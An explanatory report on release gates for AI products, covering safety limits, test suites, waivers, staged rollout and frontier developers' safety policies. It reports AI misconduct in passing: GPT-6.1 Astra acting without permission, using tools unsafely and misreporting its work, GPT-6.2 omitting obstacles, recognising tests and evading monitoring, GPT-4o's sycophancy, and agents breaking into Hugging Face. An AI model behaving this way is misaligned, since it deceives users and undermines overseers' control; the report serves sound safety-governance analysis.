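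Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. As expected, the suites don't represent ordinary traffic. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

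A test suite can also overstate the failure rate, since one full of the hardest known attacks will produce a much higher rate than most products have in use. A company should therefore write its limit as a rate on a named test, and use its own logs to estimate the rate in use separately. If the logs show kinds of attack that the suite lacks, the testers should add them.

### Absolute limits and comparisons with the last model

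An absolute limit, such as 1% of attacks succeeding, is easy to understand and stays the same when competitors release something worse. But the level of safety it requires depends on the test suite. Last year's attacks get easier to block, so a system can meet the same limit on an old suite without being any safer. Adding harder attacks raises the success rate even if the product hasn't changed. The company therefore has to review the limit whenever it revises the suite, and run the old product on the new suite to see how much of the change in the rate comes from the test.

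The main alternative is to require that a new system be no worse than an existing one. European transport regulators use this principle, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and Anthropic used a version of it when it argued that Fable 5 gave hackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 did. A comparative standard avoids an argument about how much risk is acceptable. Testers also use the same test suite and grader for both systems, so some measurement errors cancel out.

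A "no worse" standard can allow safety to decline slowly. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% and rises by a fifth with each release. On a suite of 2,000 attempts, testers would expect 20 failures from the old model and 24 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. If the company approves every release that isn't measurably worse than the last, the rate will reach 6.2% after ten releases, and no single test is likely to have detected the increase.

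*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a "slippery slope" for models that anyone can download, and warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. A company can also use a competitor's product as the baseline. If it chooses the most careless competitor, it could meet its own standard while its models become more dangerous every year.

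Detecting small differences between models takes many tests. Kaur calculates that testers need only 299 clean results to put one model's failure rate below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 3,700 tests of each model. When testers find no difference with a small suite, the reason is usually that they ran too few tests to detect one. The standard should therefore require evidence that the new model is not worse by more than a stated margin.

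The margin should be in percentage points, because the harm from a relative increase depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. The paper also recommends that companies define the baseline clearly. A sensible standard would compare each release with one fixed earlier release and also set an absolute limit that applies whatever the comparison shows.

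MLCommons' grades combine the two forms. The top grade, Excellent, allows harmful answers to at most 0.1% of requests. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced the grades, calls this limit the "current ideal" and does not derive it from an amount of harm. The other grades depend on a reference system. A product rated Good has a harmful-answer rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, so if the reference rate were 10%, a product with a rate of 14% would still be Good.

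The jailbreak benchmark has 264 plain requests. A system would have to answer all of them safely to be rated Excellent, because one harmful answer would put its rate at 0.38%, above the 0.1% limit. Even a perfect result can't rule out a true rate of 1.1%. The disguised versions bring the number of tests to about 2,900, but these aren't independent because they reuse the same 264 requests.

### What averages hide

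A company can also set separate limits for harms of different severity. An assistant that reveals a customer's password does more damage than one that mentions the customer's home town unprompted, so it makes little sense to count both toward the same limit. Separate limits let the company be strict about passwords without blocking a release over trivial errors. But the company has to fix the severity levels in advance, or somebody will be tempted to reclassify a failure that would block the release as a minor one.

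A single average can hide the failure that matters most. If a product fails at a rate of 0.1% for nine harms and 9% for the tenth, its average is 0.99%, which meets a 1% limit. Averaging across models can hide failures in the same way. In the earlier worked example, the fallback failed a fifth of the time, but the product's average could still be 1.95%.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) put 9,415 risky requests in Chinese to each of four models. Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers 11.1% of the time, MiniMax-M2.5 12.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 23.6% and Kimi-K2.5 28.4%. A product that used all four equally would average 19.0% and meet a 20% limit, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each exceed it.

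Under attack, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the seven categories of harm (18.3%) but the highest rate of unsafe answers that someone could put to practical use (13.3%). Violence and terrorism had a higher rate of unsafe answers (20.9%) but a much lower rate of usable ones (7.7%). A company that measured only the overall rate of unsafe answers would probably have fixed the wrong category first.

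A standard for a product with several models should apply each limit separately to every route and every serious harm. The company can still publish an average, but a good score for one route or harm should not make up for a bad score for another.

### A proposed limit of 0.1% for catastrophes

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, suggests different limits for failures of different severity. In safety-critical uses, agents should cause a catastrophic event in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. Breaches of hard rules, such as using a tool without permission, should be close to zero. Leaks of secrets such as passwords should face strict limits, while companies can grade minor leaks more leniently. The survey also recommends reporting stress test results separately from ordinary ones, because combining them can mislead in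 much the same way as averaging across harms.

The survey describes the 0.1% figure as a rule of thumb that "many teams" use, but it names no team and cites no study. The figure is a reasonable starting point for discussion, not an established safe level. How strict it is depends on how often the agent faces high-risk tasks. At a 0.1% failure rate, an agent that handles 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

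*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* recommends working backwards from the number of failures an operator can tolerate over a period. If an agent will handle 10,000 high-risk tasks in a quarter, and the company accepts a 10% chance of one or more catastrophes, the catastrophe rate per task can be at most about 0.001%. Showing this would take about 284,000 tests without a failure, and few companies could run that many realistic agent tasks. For failures this rare, Kaur argues that developers should admit that clean test results can't establish safety and name the other evidence they rely on. They could also remove the tool that makes the catastrophe possible.

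### Limiting failures among requests sent to a cheaper model

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference on language technology, build a limit into the router itself. The operator chooses a tolerance α for the failure rate among requests that go to the cheap model, and a small probability δ that the method misses it:

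P(failure rate among requests sent to the cheap model > α) ≤ δ

The router scores each request by estimating the chance that the cheap model will be good enough. The researchers use a set of calibration questions for which they know whether each model answered correctly. For each possible cut-off score, they count the questions above it and the failures among them, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The router uses the lowest cut-off whose bound is within the tolerance. If no cut-off qualifies, every request goes to the expensive model.

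Suppose the tolerance is 20% and δ is 10%. If 170 of the 1,000 questions above a cut-off fail, the bound is just under 19%, so the cut-off qualifies. If 190 fail, the observed rate is still below 20%, but the bound is nearly 21%, so the cut-off doesn't qualify. The method therefore doesn't treat 190 passes in 200 as proof of a 95% pass rate.

Uddin and Bauer tested it with Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one, with δ at 10%:

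| Questions | Tolerance | Share sent to the cheap model | Failure rate among them | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 30% | 37% | 28.0% | 35% |
| General knowledge | 20% | 90% | 19.1% | 87% |

On the maths questions, the usual method of choosing a cut-off without a safety margin sent 60% of requests to Mixtral and missed the tolerance, with a failure rate of 31.7%.

A failure here is a request that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one gets right. The "safety guarantees" in the title cover correct answers to exam questions, not harmful output. A developer could adapt the method by calibrating it on harmful requests and counting harmful answers instead. Keeping the comparison with the expensive model would make this a "no worse than" standard, with the weaknesses described above, because a request that both models answered harmfully would not count as a failure.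 Counting every harmful answer from the cheap model would make it an absolute limit.

The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the calibration questions. It covers the average failure rate across all requests sent to the cheap model, so the rate for a particular subject can exceed the tolerance. The search for a cut-off relies on the failure rate falling as the cut-off rises, which was true for more than 99% of the steps the researchers checked. They used one pair of models and one random split of the data, so the results could differ somewhat with another pair or split.

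The biggest obstacle to using the method for safety is its assumption that future requests will resemble those in the calibration set. An attacker who adds text to a request to change its score, as in the experiments on steering routers, breaks that assumption, and the bound no longer holds even if the developer's calculations are correct. To use the method against attackers, a developer would need to include such altered requests in the calibration set and recalibrate as new attacks appeared. At a tolerance of 0.1%, each calibration would require at least 2,300 harmful requests above the cut-off, with no failures.

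## How a gate blocks a release

A company can write a precise safety standard, fail to meet it and release the product anyway. A release gate is meant to prevent this. It has three parts: a required check, such as the ransomware test on every route; someone with the authority to stop the release; and a default consequence. If the product fails the check, or nobody runs it, the product stays unreleased until someone acts.

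A gate blocks a release by default, so nothing goes out until somebody has recorded a pass or signed a waiver. This default is easy to leave out. Suppose the testers send their results to the launch team on Thursday for a Monday launch. If the product goes out on Monday unless somebody objects, the company has only a review, however thorough the tests were.

| Arrangement | After a bad result | If nobody reads the result |
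|---|---|---|
| Report, such as a system card | The company publishes it, often on release day | The release goes ahead |
| Advisory review | The launch team considers it and may go ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Gate | The release stops unless a named person grants a waiver | The release stops |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements because, after internal tests, it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and the need for stronger safeguards. The pause was based on a capability threshold, not a test of the safeguards.

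### A router that can call only approved routes

Staff can't check every switch between models, so software has to enforce the gate. The company keeps a list of approved routes, and its router and gateway can call only the routes on that list. The test record for each route should include:

- the route's entry from the inventory, with the model's exact version, host and settings
- the version of the test suite, the date and the result for each harm
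- the name of the person who approved the route, and the date the approval expires.

Software can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the full text of a route's settings. Changing one word of the system prompt changes the fingerprint. Before each call, the gateway compares the route's fingerprint with those on the list. If it finds no match, it sends the user a fixed message instead of calling the model. In the example of the company with 14 reachable routes, this check would have caught the outage backup that ran without its help-desk prompt, because the designers had intended that route to include the prompt.

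A business can fingerprint only what it can see, so the fingerprint stays the same if a supplier changes a model without changing its name. Approvals therefore need expiry dates, and the business should ask for a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one.

Zuplo lets whoever manages the gateway change a fallback within about a minute. The gate would achieve little if the same person could also add the new model to the approved list, so someone else should control the list. If the gateway can't read the list, it should refuse requests until it can.

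### Events that reopen the gate

An approval covers only the configuration that passed. Some changes affect a single route, while others affect the whole product:

| Event | What may have changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New fallback | An untested model can answer | The new route in full, and hand-overs to it from other models |
| Retrained router | Which requests reach each model | The whole product, including attempts to steer the router |
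| Changed system prompt | How every model with that prompt behaves | Every route that uses the prompt |
| New host | Server settings, compression or the host's own classifiers | Every route on that host |
| Changed safety classifier | Which requests it blocks or sends to a fallback | The routes it protects, with harmless requests too |
| New tool | How much damage a harmful action can do | Every route that can use the tool |
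| Supplier's model update | The model behind the same name | Every route that uses the model |
| Newly reported jailbreak | Nothing in the product, but the old test is out of date | The new attack on every route |

A retrained router needs less testing if the company has already applied its limit to each route. If every route fails less than 1% of the time, so does any mixture of them. The company still needs to test the whole product, because the new router may send harder requests to some routes. A company that approved only the product's average would have to measure the new traffic shares and recalculate the average.

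Suppliers can update their models often. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 October, reports a separate set of safety tests for an update to the two models. OpenAI's list of such records, *Deployment safety*, also includes a Luna update dated 29 October. A business that used Luna as its quota fallback, as in Zuplo's sample settings, would have had to rerun its release-gate tests twice in a month unless it could stay on an older version. OpenAI's tests couldn't replace the business's own because they didn't cover the business's system prompt and tools.

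Test records can also change after a release. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), partly to clarify which tests it had built after training. A company that relies on a supplier's test record should note which version it read.

### Staged release and rollback

After a product passes, the company can release it to 1% of users, then 10%, and continue only if no serious problem appears. The company can also release particular abilities in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's stronger hacking functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

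A small first stage is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a product receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A first stage that handles 1% of traffic would receive about ten harmful requests a day. If the product fails on 1% of those, it will give about one harmful answer every ten days, and somebody still has to notice it. Staging works much better for faults that affect many ordinary conversations.

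Each stage needs a stopping rule and someone on duty who can apply it. People can be slow to act on an alarm. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. In a staged release, an automatic stop could shorten such a delay.

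Rollback means returning to the last approved configuration. The company has to restore the model, system prompt, classifiers and router settings together, because restoring only the model could create a combination that nobody has tested. It must also keep that configuration available.

A developer can't roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because it can't recall their copies. Releasing a downloadable model therefore justifies a stricter gate than a release the developer can reverse in a day. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a downloadable model for the second time that summer to run more safety tests, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported.

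### An outage with no approved backup

Suppose the primary model behind the company's help desk fails for four hours. The only available backup is the other company's model, which did not pass the gate because 12 of 300 attempts to make it write a phishing email succeeded. That rate is 4%, and the limit is 1%.

The help desk receives 10,000 questions an hour, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to get a phishing email. During the four-hour outage, it receives 40,000 questions, 40 of them harmful. The company has prewritten answers to its most common questions, which make up 60% of the total.

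| Choice | Questions answered | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse service and show a fixed message | 0 | 0 |
| Limited service with prewritten answers | 24,000 | 0 |
| Full service on the backup, under a waiver | 40,000 | 1.6 |

The last figure holds only if real requests succeed as often as the test attacks. If attackers hear about the outage and send ten times as many harmful requests, the expected number of harmful answers rises to 16. If nobody had tested the backup, the company would know only that the number of harmful answers was between 0 and 40.

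For most shops, limited service is the best choice. The 16,000 customers whose questions have no prewritten answer can usually wait four hours. A waiver is easier to defend where delay can hurt people, such as at a pharmacy whose customers ask about a missed dose. But the phishing test doesn't measure the quality of the backup's medical advice, so the pharmacy would need a separate test for that.

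The company might prefer to limit the backup to answering questions about deliveries. That would be a new route with a new system prompt, and it would need its own test, so the company should prepare and approve the limited service before an outage.

If the company does choose a waiver, the record could read:

> The backup model may answer help-desk questions from 09:40 to 13:40 today, for signed-in customers only. It failed the phishing test because 12 of 300 attempts (4%) succeeded, and the limit is 1%. We accept this risk because customers have urgent questions that our prewritten answers don't cover. The head of security grants this waiver. Two staff members will watch flagged answers and can switch the backup model off.

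The gateway should remove the route from its list automatically at 13:40. The company should also decide in advance which failures nobody may waive, such as leaks of other customers' data, because a manager would find it hard to decide that calmly during an outage.

### A gate in use over 38 runs

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Alexandre Maiorano describes four weeks with an automatic gate on a marketing assistant that his company used internally. The assistant combined eight specialised agents and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each time a developer merged new code, the gate ran a set of test conversations and measured five things:

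| Measure | Limit | Results in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers with sources, where the task needed them | At least 80% | 50–100% |

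A version that met every limit moved forward. If any score fell below 70% of its limit, the gate rejected the version. If a score missed its limit by less than that, the gate held the version for engineers to examine. The rejection point for safety was 66.5%, so a version that failed three in ten safety tests would only have been held. That seems far too lenient for an automatic safety gate.

The gate passed 36 runs, held none and rejected the first two, in which the assistant gave sources for only half the answers that needed them. In the third run it gave sources for every answer that needed them, and no later version failed.

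Removing the safety measure from the gate would not have changed any of the 38 results. The safety score also never varied between runs of the same test set, even though the company produced more than 20 internal releases. For example, it was 97.0% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96.0% in all eight runs with 106 tests. The same tests may have failed each time, with nobody obliged to fix the failures because the score was above 95%.

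Maiorano based the limits on the assistant's performance before the study. It had completed about 92–95% of tasks, so he chose a limit of 80%, leaving a margin of 12 to 15 points. Limits like this are useful for detecting a sharp decline, but not for judging whether the original level was good enough. If the assistant had started at 70%, the same margin would have produced a limit of 55–58%.

He also reports that the gate let no severe failures through. But the only severe failures in his analysis are the two versions that the gate rejected, so the analysis can't reveal any that it missed. To look for missed failures, two people reviewed 60 test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate in 67% and 63% of cases, and the second person's agreement was no better than chance. This is partly because 16 of the 20 cases that the gate rejected were too slow, which reviewers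 couldn't see in the text. But an AI judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

A company can learn more about its gate by running it on a version that should fail, perhaps one with the safety classifier switched off. This would also expose programming mistakes. For example, the simplified code in Maiorano's paper treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time, so as written it would reject an assistant for answering in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it passed a version that took eight seconds.

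### How GPT-4o's update got through

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and it used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The other automated tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results and launched the update.

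No rule required OpenAI to stop the release because of the testers' doubts, so nobody needed a waiver. The testers' opinion was advisory, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A small trial with real users couldn't settle the matter either, because people tend to like flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely, and the missing test supports that view.

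The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. A gate therefore has to test the combined update, even if each change has already passed on its own.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised several changes:

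- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise covers problems that OpenAI can't measure exactly. The company said it would block a launch on qualitative evidence even when user trials looked good. This would have helped in April, but "felt slightly off" is hard to turn into a limit. A company could instead let any designated tester stop a launch by filing a written objection, until a named person answered it in writing. That person could still make the wrong choice, but others could later see who made it and why.

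### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

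In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. However, it had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes this as a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI made its decision the day before its annual developer conference, so an upcoming public event doesn't always override a safety concern.

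OpenAI seems to have compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the new model did worse in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't identify them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model missed a limit that OpenAI had set in advance or whether managers judged the results too poor after seeing them. In both cases, the company stopped a release because of safety tests, which it had not done with GPT-4o.

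The next version shows why a published limit would help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In its safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI admits that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI dropped 6.1.

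There are innocent explanations. GPT-6.2 may have declined less than GPT-6.1, and it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI may also have fixed the problem of the model acting without permission. But OpenAI could also have relaxed its standard, and nobody outside the company can rule that out without knowing the limit and both models' scores.

In early tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. It then made the model refuse more high-risk requests and reserved looser cybersecurity settings for a separately approved group. These changes made GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Repairing a model after a bad result is a sensible use of a gate if testers repeat both the attacks and the harmless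 requests on the repaired version.

### Objections to gates

A team that knows the test may improve its score without improving the product. In Maiorano's study, the developers used the gate's list of failures to decide what to work on, which is useful but makes a high score less informative. He argues that they didn't overfit to the test, because the success rate fell slightly as they expanded it from 59 to 133 conversations and made it harder. This is reasonable evidence for ordinary tasks but weak evidence for safety, where the score hardly changed. The private part of the suite protects better against overfitting.

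The product itself can also do better in tests than in use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading one form of monitoring. Such a model can pass a gate it should fail, so the company needs to monitor it closely after release and be able to roll it back quickly.

Deadlines put pressure on whoever grants waivers, so neither a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date nor the engineer who built the product should have that power. Whoever decides needs to be senior enough to refuse a waiver even when that disappoints a large customer. Every waiver should expire, and the company's directors should see how many are granted. If half of all releases need one, either the limits are badly chosen or the company is ignoring them. Even then, the company is better off than one with no gate, because its records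 show the problem.

The most serious practical objection to a gate is that it can delay a safety fix. The ransomware test described earlier uses up to 210,000 prompts. At five seconds per prompt, roughly the speed of Maiorano's tests, the full test would take 12 days if the prompts ran one after another, or about three hours if 100 ran at once. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, and making users wait for a full test would probably have done more harm than good.

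A company can avoid most of this delay by matching the testing to the type of fix. Removing a route or returning to an approved version shouldn't require a new test, unless the old version has a newly discovered flaw. For an emergency change to a prompt or classifier, the company can run the short suite of 200 attempts first and the full suite within a few days. The emergency approval should expire automatically if the full suite isn't run. Even a change meant to make a model safer needs the full test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's child-safety results with Anthropic's app prompt showed.

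## What company policies and laws require before release

A company that sets up its own release gate can also remove it. A published safety policy makes that more embarrassing, and a law can make it illegal. Four questions show how much each policy or law would do for a product with several routes:

1. Does the duty apply to a model, a group of models or a whole service?
2. Would it cover a fallback model or a changed router?
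3. Does it contain a limit that a test could show the product to have missed?
4. Who can stop the release?

Many company policies follow from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. These policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons and very large cyberattacks. They usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that wrote fake bank emails for anyone who asked.

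### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and for more than two years it worked somewhat like a release gate. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose abilities were well short of the policy's danger thresholds. Once a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. If it couldn't do so immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

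Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, gives Anthropic's two main reasons. One is that a developer who pauses alone falls behind, leaving competitors with weaker safeguards to set the pace. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

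The second reason is a problem for any gate based on what a model can do. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3 then replaced that threshold with a higher one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

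The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. From the second version of the policy on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also recognise that breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny that a worrying report probably won't.

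Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still contains some commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
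| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but doesn't meet either condition, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

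Anthropic also promises to keep its safety classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", regardless of what its competitors do. Using a fixed earlier system as the baseline keeps the standard from slowly declining. But the policy doesn't specify a test, attack budget or margin for the comparison, so two testers could disagree about whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

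Anthropic's policy covers fallback models but wouldn't stop the release of an untested one. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, which would include a fallback such as Opus 4.8. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Neither a weaker fallback nor a new router would meet that condition. Anthropic can describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next report, which may be months after users first encounter them.

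Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full report. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

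### OpenAI's rewrite and Google DeepMind's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and some changes to existing ones. If OpenAI changes how it deploys a model so much that earlier safety reports no longer apply, it has to assess the model again. That could include giving an old model a new role as a fallback, but OpenAI decides whether the change is big enough. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, company leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

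In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) also links the stricter safeguards to the growing hacking abilities of OpenAI's models.

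In November, OpenAI said it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The incident had shown that an isolated computing environment can't contain a highly capable model by itself. A release gate would have come too late to prevent that attack, so developers of the most capable models also need checks before training and testing, even if the product never reaches the public.

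Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for its models. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. A fallback model below every critical level wouldn't need a safety case under this rule, even if it were easy to jailbreak.

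None of the three companies has published a rule that caps the attack success rate on every route, as the ransomware standard in the earlier example does.

### How researchers scored the published frameworks

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI compared twelve developers' safety frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company on 65 weighted criteria and gives a supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

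The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Decision-making and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying each other's practices. The biggest gap is in oversight, where they can borrow from older industries. Risk analysis has the lowest achievable score, which fits the view that nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

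Under the benchmark, a company should set measurable conditions in pairs: if a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. For example, if a model can write working ransomware, fewer than 1% of attackers' attempts to obtain it may succeed. The company should also explain why that limit keeps the total risk tolerable, and commit to pausing if it can't meet the limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

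Stopping conditions are more common than these scores might suggest. The evaluation nonprofit METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve policies and for halting development in eight. But a company that "may consider" a pause can continue without breaking its policy. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

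The study scored what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. The scores reflect whether a commitment was present more than its quality. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a low score partly measures distance from the group's preferred design. Anthropic's 34% applies to the policy it had before version 3. The point about undefined limits is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

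### Whose hacking threshold comes first?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, asked whether the three companies' thresholds would react to the same model. For hacking, the versions it compared differ a great deal:

| Company | When the threshold applies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
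| OpenAI, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | The model adds enough to high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | What happens as a result |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold | Nothing |

A model could meet OpenAI's High threshold by automating attacks but not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, perhaps because attackers already had equally good tools. The companies would then treat the same model differently, even though both had followed their own policies.

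The paper's claim that Anthropic has no threshold for hacking is correct about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 mentioned serious cyberattacks but left the threshold and safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 removed the topic. However, Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with Californian law and other regulations. Anthropic describes it as covering cyber offence, with tiers for judging a model's capability. This framework also explains how the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) could report that every member of the industry body, including Anthropic, had named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

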